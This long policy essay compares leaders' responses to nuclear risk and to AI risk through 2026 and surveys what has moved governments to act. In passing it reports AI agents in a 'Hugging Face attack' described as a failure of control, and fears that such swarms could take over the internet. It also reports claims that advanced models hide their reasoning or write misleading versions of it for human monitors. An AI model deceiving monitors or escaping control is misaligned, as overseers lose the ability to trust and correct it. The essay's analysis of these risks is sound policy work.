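Governments can monitor AI to some extent, though less easily than a weapons programme. Several of the writers Hatz reviews want governments to track advanced chips as inspectors track uranium. Baker, who studied how countries check nuclear treaties, thinks this could make AI about as manageable as nuclear weapons if governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but admit that a hidden stock is harder to detect because chips aren't radioactive. They also admit that once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that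 make up the trained system, other people can copy them without limit. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast with fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants. Governments therefore have a fair chance of noticing who trains the largest models, but very little chance of tracking who uses a copy.

The exception in the fourth row concerns authority. An American president can order an American company to withdraw a product, whereas Truman had no power to order Stalin to stop work on a bomb. Where the leading AI companies are in one country, its government can do a good deal alone, though the American government still cannot command companies in China.

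AI's commercial value makes it a much harder test than nuclear risk. Dismantling a missile saves a government money, though some people lose their jobs, while slowing AI means giving up new medicines, tax revenue and growth. In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company was boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion.

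### Where nuclear weapons are the harder case

By the 1950s the American and Soviet governments relied on nuclear weapons for their security, so each saw deep cuts as a risk to national survival. No government yet depends on AI to that extent. In this respect AI in 2026 resembles nuclear technology in its first years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's history, proposals that would normally have seemed naive were seriously considered then.

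That advantage may not last. If Washington and Beijing come to believe that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the other, neither will want to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues have already adapted nuclear deterrence to this situation under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

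AI may also give its builders a selfish reason to be careful that nuclear weapons did not. A stored warhead doesn't harm its owner unless someone fires it or has an accident with it, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm the company that built it and the country that hosts it, regardless of who was ahead in the race. Caution can therefore benefit them even if their rivals aren't cautious. But this gives leaders a reason to be careful only if they believe the system might escape, and many don't.

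Nuclear weapons are the easier case on five of the seven features, but whether they are easier overall depends on which feature caused the earlier failure. The attempt at international control in 1946 failed mainly because neither government would trust the other with its security, but leaders also neglected the nuclear danger because prevention won them no votes. If distrust was decisive, the nuclear case was harder than AI is now, and failure there implies less than Branwen thought. If neglect was decisive, AI looks worse, since preventing an AI disaster wins just as few votes and is much more expensive.

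### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser's 2013 post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* includes a case for optimism whose structure Muehlhauser credited to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Neither endorsed it. It has three steps:

1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI. Performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and new ideas often took years of adjustment to work well.
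2. Given such signals, leaders will probably take safety measures. Governments had acted on asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, and AI would threaten leaders and their own people more directly than warming does.
3. Given safety measures, leaders will manage the arrival of AI. They can find good advisers by simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates, and can use early AI systems to help make later ones safe.

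Muehlhauser doubted every step of the argument. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, thought that leaders often ignored warnings, and expected their safety measures to be inadequate. Even moderate doubts about each step make the whole argument much less likely to hold. If the chance of signals is 90%, and we assume for illustration a 70% chance that leaders then act and a 50% chance that their measures then suffice, the chance that all three happen is 31.5%.

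Some readers of the post disputed the second step. One thought AI had the same incentive problem as climate change, since a researcher who slows down bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefits with everyone. Another expected methods for controlling weak AI, such as reward and punishment, to work well until AI became stronger than people, giving leaders false confidence in the meantime.

Thirteen years later, the first step has held up well. There have been many signals, some from models the public cannot use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, lists the Hugging Face attack and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The rule about laureates would also have worked, since Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has warned publicly about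 AI since 2023.

It is less certain whether signals lead to suitable action. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly involve an AI far weaker than the kind that could kill everyone. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, governments might well respond without restricting superintelligence. This is a good objection to relying on disasters in general, but it applies only partly to the Hugging Face incident. The agents were weak compared with a superintelligence, but the incident was a failure of control, and Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. However, two months after the attack, President Trump called the danger a hoax.

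### Two bombs in eighty years

Before he studied the Cuban missile crisis, Jonah Sinick was optimistic partly because armies had used only two nuclear weapons, fewer than he had expected. He also thought the arguments about AI were no harder to follow than those about climate change, and that they would reach politicians through scientists and advisers long before AI became dangerous.

One reader replied that almost destroying the world is a poor sign of competence. Another raised survivorship bias, which Sinick thought a minor problem because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. A third objection is that heads of government may not deserve the credit for avoiding nuclear war. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre, judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false and told his superiors so. If peace depended on people like Petrov,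 it is weaker evidence of leaders' competence, and a company might have nobody in that position when an AI system fails.

Sinick's point is weakest as a guide to AI because it concerns the use of a weapon, not its construction. Leaders have a bad record on construction. They built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and avoided disaster by then not firing them. With an AI that its builders can't control, there might be no separate decision to use it, so building it would be the dangerous step.

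### The companies that signed and kept building

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Their companies went on building more powerful systems. Like Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, the statement gave no probability and required no action.

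Amodei has explained the apparent contradiction. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He argues that if careful companies stopped, people would lose such benefits or authoritarian governments would take the lead. He hoped instead that Anthropic could get companies to compete on safety. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

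Whether this reasoning works depends partly on how much a careful company speeds up the race. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if the careful one wins and 10% if either of the others does. The overall risk is about 8.3%. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 10%, so it should stay. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by more than a fifth, the world would be safer without it. Nobody knows the real figures. Using a model of technology races that Hatz summarises, Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can backfire by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

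Karpf distrusts the arrangement. He grants that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, as Amodei says, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The leading company in any industry may gain from rules that hold back its competitors. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

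He did change his position in 2026. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By September 2026 he thought they could learn a great deal from current models, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Altman supported slowing down, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

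Amodei went further on 30 November. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. One would expect this gap in a collective action problem, since a company that waits alone loses ground. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently did not think the 14-day wait would cost it much.

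Some people who build these systems think their employers are doing too little. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers also told her that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some employees want to stop training new models, and several fear that executives will put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

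One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson warned that this would not make them safe. Toby Ord's history of the Manhattan Project suggests that leaks would be another problem. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, and Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate. A leading company would then have little time for safety work before others caught up.

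### What governments did in 2026

Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's order on AI oversight and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. Outsiders can't judge it well, since by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

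Three months after the order, Trump dismissed the danger altogether. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his posts of 14 September, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. He also thought limits would help China. In the same posts, he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which seems to contradict his claim that the risks are a hoax. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed.

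His tone then softened. At the end of September he hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

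Leaders mostly spoke gravely about nuclear risk and did less than their words implied. Trump did almost the reverse with AI. His government withdrew a company's best models from use three months before he called the danger a hoax, so his statements would have been a poor guide to his policy. He is also a clear exception to the carry-over claim, because he said in November that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons.

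International efforts on AI have produced promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries in AI, the agreement can't do what the nuclear treaties did, because those treaties bound the countries with most of the weapons.

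Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can put the subject on the agenda but cannot make the large countries agree.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown in AI that nuclear negotiators never faced. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like that. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for an exemption.

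On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with rivals.

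There is a real case against an exemption, because companies allowed to slow down together could also use that permission to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. The public would struggle to tell caution from collusion. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question about an exemption opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The government could provide that guidance fairly easily, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, sits on Trump's task force.

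A law that made every company wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a deal with one another. It would also end the disadvantage of waiting alone. But American companies would have to wait while Chinese ones might not, which is Trump's main objection to regulation.

### Is it the nuclear pattern again?

Leaders' response to AI so far resembles their response to nuclear risk in some ways. Powerful people signed a one-sentence warning about AI and carried on as before, each side cites the other as a reason not to stop, and the broadest agreements are not binding. Scientists have also played a similar role. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret and warned politicians of the danger. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, judged his success limited or ambiguous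 at best.

Other parts are new. Amodei has asked the government to slow his industry down, which makers of nuclear weapons did not do. The American government also restricted particular AI models before any catastrophe, whereas it did not accept a binding limit on its nuclear activities outside Antarctica until 1963. The rules for restricting models are secret, so it is unclear whether the government would do it again, and on what grounds.

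The record is too short to show which pattern will hold. December 2026 is three and a half years after the 2023 statement. In February 1949, three and a half years after Hiroshima, an observer would have seen a failed plan for international control and a growing American arsenal. That observer could have correctly predicted the arms race without foreseeing the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the deep cuts in warheads.

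Leaders may have less time to respond to AI than they have had with nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. That period ends between March and September 2027. Guterres's deadline for a global framework is in November.

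## What has moved leaders to act, and what does that imply for building support now?

Leaders may have little time to respond to AI, so anyone hoping to hurry them needs to know what has made leaders act before. Three of the four cases below concern nuclear weapons, and the fourth concerns the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A decision that follows a crisis or a protest may have had other causes, so the best evidence that the event mattered is a private document, or a change of position soon afterward that nothing else explains well.

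### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis led fairly directly to the hotline. On the last day of the crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had his answer read out on Moscow radio because the usual channels were too slow. Six weeks later American diplomats formally proposed a direct link, and the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. The hotline cost little, and both sides had just seen why they needed it.

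The test ban of August 1963 is harder to explain. Diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered one that exempted underground tests, and Moscow refused. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted much the same terms. The crisis is the obvious reason, and in December 1962 Khrushchev had written to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests for good.

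Historians have suggested other reasons for the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), stresses public alarm about fallout. He reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave more credit to protest groups and the chemist Linus Pauling than to arms control officials. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty was part of a wider settlement over Germany, because it helped keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. China's bomb programme was another motive. During the final talks, Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or let the United States do so.

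These explanations are compatible. Protest explains why the treaty covered the tests that caused fallout. Beard and Bronson (2023) write in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had met since 1957, did much of the preparatory work for the treaty. The crisis better explains why Khrushchev agreed in 1963 and not in 1962, although his quarrel with China became public that summer, which could also explain the timing.

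The public mattered again when the treaty reached the Senate. The White House counted about 15 early letters to Congress against the treaty for every one in favor. Kennedy encouraged a campaign for it by business leaders, clergy and scientists, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

Fear also led leaders to build more weapons. After the crisis, a Soviet diplomat told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again, and Moscow spent the rest of the decade catching up in long-range missiles.

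### The Freeze, a film and Ronald Reagan

In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal grew into the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought perhaps a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters supported a freeze in most of the states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a version in May 1983, but the two governments never adopted a freeze.

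On 10 October 1983 President Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He already thought this, so the entry doesn't show that the film changed his policy, though people often quote it as proof. About 100 million Americans watched the film that November, and polls found little change in their opinions about nuclear policy either.

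Historians disagree about how much Reagan changed. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he turned towards negotiation between October 1983 and January 1984. In those months he saw the film *The Day After*, heard a briefing on American war plans and learned that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might have frightened Moscow. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons to 1945.

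The dates support Lettow on what Reagan wanted. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own. By April 1982 he was already saying that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Fischer may still be right about Reagan's manner, since Reagan gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984.

The influence of public pressure is clearer in what Reagan offered and when. His 1981 offer came weeks after enormous protests in Western Europe, and some of his officials supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse. In an April 1982 speech, he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to funding for new missiles and to Reagan's re-election. The campaign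 seems to have influenced the White House by putting votes at risk, without changing anyone's mind about the danger.

The Freeze also met resistance that more warnings about nuclear war would not have overcome. Peter Sandman, who was active in the movement, recalls in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* that many listeners agreed the arms race might end in catastrophe but found Soviet domination more frightening. They needed a proposal that reduced the danger of nuclear war without seeming to leave them vulnerable to the Soviets.

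### Gorbachev and common security

American protests can't explain why Moscow accepted an offer in 1987 that it had rejected in 1981. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, thought about security differently from his predecessors. In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme published *Common Security*, which argued that a country cannot make itself safe by making its rival less safe. Georgi Arbatov, a member of the commission, advised the Soviet leadership. Richard Rhodes writes in *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) that Gorbachev read the report and discussed its ideas with Arbatov and Palme.

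Gorbachev's actions fit the idea. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months while the Americans continued theirs. Under the INF Treaty, he agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846, terms that earlier Soviet leaders would have called a defeat.

The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen credited the change to contacts between Soviet reformers and Western scholars and politicians. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on economic decline. Gorbachev gave good evidence for their view when he told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Others believe Reagan's military spending forced him to act.

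Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to change something, but it doesn't explain his choice, because the economy was also in trouble under Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, who kept building missiles. Gorbachev found in the Palme Commission's ideas a way to spend less without feeling that he had surrendered. Those ideas had been available for three years when he took power, but had had little effect in Moscow until then.

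### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

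Many people credit the Montreal Protocol to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in May 1985. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected this in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole, so the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made people readier to accept a worst case, even though it was not on the official agenda. She is probably right that negotiators could not forget it, but the hole alone would not have produced a treaty if CFCs had been as hard to give up as coal.

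The American government faced an unusually easy choice. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion up to 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could gain little by leaving the effort to others.

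Evidence helped persuade DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to act. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It also expected to sell the substitutes, so by then it could afford to accept the evidence.

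### Matching the remedy to the reason

A campaigner should find out why a particular leader is doing little before deciding what to say. The table lists the main explanations for inaction and the remedy each implies.

| Why the leader does little | What might help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts the danger | Evidence from a trusted source | The ozone panel and DuPont |
| Avoids thinking about it | A limited step that is easy to take now | A hotline |
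| Gains nothing by acting | Votes, money or a penalty for staying out | The Freeze in Congress, the ozone treaty's trade rules |
| Sees no better option | A worked-out alternative | Common security, substitutes for CFCs |

These four cases are all successes, so they can't show how often the same ingredients fail. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy was detailed and supported by frightening evidence and eminent scientists, but it failed because Stalin's government would not accept it.

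The reasons for inaction also combine, so curing one may achieve nothing. In a simple model, a leader adopts a measure if

*p* × *e* × *v* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of the catastrophe as the leader sees it, *e* is the share of that risk the measure would remove, *v* is what prevention is worth to the leader, and *c* is what the leader would lose politically by acting. Suppose *p* is 1%, *e* is 5%, *v* is 1,000 and *c* is 2. Then *p* × *e* × *v* is 0.5, which is less than *c*, so the leader does nothing. A warning that doubles *p* raises the product only to 1. A better measure, which removes 25% of the risk, raises it to 2.5, and the leader acts. The leader would also act, without becoming any more worried, if the original measure were changed so that *c* fell to 0.4.

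Warnings are much more useful when a leader starts out unconcerned. If the leader had put the risk at 1 in 10,000, good evidence that it was 1% would multiply the left side by 100. But McNamara didn't need such evidence, and neither do the company heads who have signed statements about extinction from AI.

### What persuasion can do

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the effect, using matched answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

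Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median rose from the range around 50% to the one around 70%. That overstates the change, since the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of participants did not change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

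Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, though the result resembles that of the forecasting tournament, where months of argument changed hardly any minds.

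The audience was also very unusual. Its median answer beforehand was about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the second survey right after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted or led anyone to act. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The event's two organizers also ran the study. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers, but very weak evidence that it would move a senator who has had a dozen briefings.

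Wording can matter as much as argument. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an experiment in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly caused it. The figure was 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and 77% when they also told people to assume that life would become much better. But because these opinions shifted so easily, they may easily shift back.

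Experiments only partly support Sandman's warning that fear deepens denial. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 papers and found that frightening messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour a little, worked better when they also told people what to do, and did not reliably backfire under any conditions it identified. Most of the experiments were about health, where a frightened person can stop smoking or see a doctor. An ordinary citizen has no such remedy for nuclear war, so Sandman's advice to offer people something they can do seems sound even if he exaggerates the danger of scaring them.

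Sandman also describes a "seesaw". Someone torn between two thoughts, that a disaster would be awful and that it is unlikely, tends to argue for whichever one the speaker leaves out. A campaigner might therefore do better with an undecided legislator by admitting that nuclear war is unlikely in any one year and letting the legislator object that it would still be terrible. Sandman bases this on four decades of consulting rather than controlled experiments.

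### The two measures nuclear experts favoured

Campaigners also need something specific to ask for. In a 2024 forecasting study by Williams and colleagues, experts and superforecasters judged six general policies for reducing nuclear risk, and both groups preferred the same two.

One proposal is a secure crisis network that leaders could use to talk in pairs or as a group. It would have to survive cyberattacks and physical damage. Supporters cited the confusion during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Sceptics answered that some governments have ignored existing hotlines, and that a leader could use the network to spread false information.

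The other is a set of "failsafe reviews". Each nuclear-armed government would study how a false alarm, technical fault or human error could lead to the use of its weapons, and then fix the weaknesses it found. The United States announced a similar review in 2022. A government can do most of this alone, without trusting its rivals. Critics thought accidents were a small part of the total risk and doubted that North Korea or Israel would take part.

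The participants also estimated how much each policy would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2045, how likely governments were to adopt it, and how much $500 million for a non-profit campaign would improve the odds. The table gives the medians.

| Policy | Group | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | Experts | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Crisis network | Superforecasters | 15% | 10% | 18% |
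| Failsafe reviews | Experts | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Failsafe reviews | Superforecasters | 10% | 7% | 10% |

These figures give a rough cost per life saved. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, so the network would cut it by 1.25 percentage points. The campaign would make adoption 10 points more likely, so on average it would cut the risk by 0.125 points. If a catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, that cut would save at least 12,500 lives on average, at about $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about 1,200 lives, at roughly $420,000 each. Both costs are far below the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life.

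The calculation multiplies medians that came from different people, and no one has run such a campaign to see what $500 million would buy. Experts with longer careers were also more sceptical that policies would help. But even on the superforecasters' figures, the network campaign would be a poor use of money only if the result were wrong by a factor of more than twenty. The $500 million is more than ten years of recent private giving to the whole nuclear field.

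Smaller groups judged policies for particular rivalries. Twenty-five experts considered a new Russian-American treaty like New START. Their median forecasts were a 20% cut in risk and a 20% chance of adoption. Ten considered regular high-level talks between Washington and Beijing. They expected a 25% cut in risk and gave the talks a 45% chance of adoption, the highest among these options. A single summit between adversaries did not change the median participant's forecast.

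### Arguments from present benefits

Many writers on existential risk appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2015) accepts this argument but doubts that it moves most people. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years from now by 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years from now by 8%. At those rates, a life saved in 20 years counts for about 1/87 of a life saved today, and a life saved in a century for about 1/2,200.

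Baum recommends starting with measures that people have other reasons to want. Almost all the catastrophes he lists could happen soon, so preventing them also protects people alive now. Many measures have "co-benefits", or benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Food stockpiles help after ordinary disasters, better public health systems help with ordinary diseases, and peace saves money. Officials can also build precautions into work they already do, which Baum calls "mainstreaming". For example, the Nuclear Security Summits that President Obama began focused on keeping nuclear material from terrorists, but Baum thinks they also strengthened the general taboo on using nuclear weapons.

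This is good advice for getting started, but it favours measures that require little sacrifice. Baum acknowledges that immediate nuclear disarmament or giving up AI might require so much sacrifice that only the far future could justify them. In 2026 much of the argument about AI is over whether to slow it down, and slowing down has few co-benefits for the companies or governments that would have to do it.

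Shulman and Thornley make a stronger claim, that governments should spend far more even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and consider a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine Americans would die in one, the programme would save on average

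330,000,000 × 0.055% = 181,500 American lives

At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately and gets the benefit after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

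The case for the programme depends on its reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points, a figure the paper supports with a thought experiment rather than data. The programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.062 points. The paper uses Toby Ord's estimates to put the total risk over a decade at about 1.85%, so the programme would need to remove only one-thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the true risk were ten times lower, it would have to remove a third, which is a lot to expect of any programme.

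Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI. The nuclear part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe of the size they consider by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. This makes the nuclear spending easier to defend than the whole programme.

They think governments could adopt such a policy because American agencies already have to weigh costs and benefits when they write major regulations. But the order that requires this exempts military and foreign affairs, which include most nuclear policy. An official who wanted to use this argument to support a crisis network would have to persuade the Pentagon and the State Department to weigh costs and benefits voluntarily.

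### Persuading elites or the public

After Hiroshima, American atomic scientists tried to influence both the public and policymakers. The founders of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago wanted to educate the public because they believed public pressure was the key to making politicians act responsibly. Many of them also helped set up what became the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, to be near the people making decisions. Beard and Bronson think such efforts helped make the world safer.

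Whether to focus on policymakers or the public depends on who can block the measure. A president can order a failsafe review without asking voters, so a few well-informed advisers may be enough. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Kennedy had to win over the public even after Khrushchev had agreed to the test ban. Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said in a talk broadcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2022) that nuclear groups had mostly talked to policymakers, which she thought was important but insufficient.

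Public campaigns have their own problems. Bertrand Russell, who helped found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, saw that newspapers were getting used to the campaign. He then helped start the Committee of 100, which broke the law peacefully to keep the press reporting. Campaigns that need ever more dramatic acts to stay in the news may alienate the officials who would have to carry out their proposals. Public campaigns can also make an issue partisan, a serious problem when a treaty needs votes from both parties.

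### One hazard or all of them

In the four historical cases, leaders agreed to something narrow, such as a telegraph link, an end to above-ground nuclear tests or a cut in a particular family of gases. None was trying to reduce global catastrophic risk in general. Because these aims were specific, opponents could not easily claim to support them already, as almost anyone can when the aim is a safer world.

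Working on all hazards together makes more sense for research, food reserves and emergency planning, which help in many disasters. It can also protect a field when interest shifts from one hazard to another. But a crisis network doesn't help with a volcanic eruption, and a campaign for both a crisis network and volcano preparedness gives legislators two unrelated things to understand.

Nuclear risk can be a good introduction to AI risk for people who already take nuclear risk seriously. Defence officials know how false alarms arise and why rivals might want limits that both can check. But comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also encourage the wrong response. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Its members had evidently concluded from nuclear history that the United States should build it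 first.

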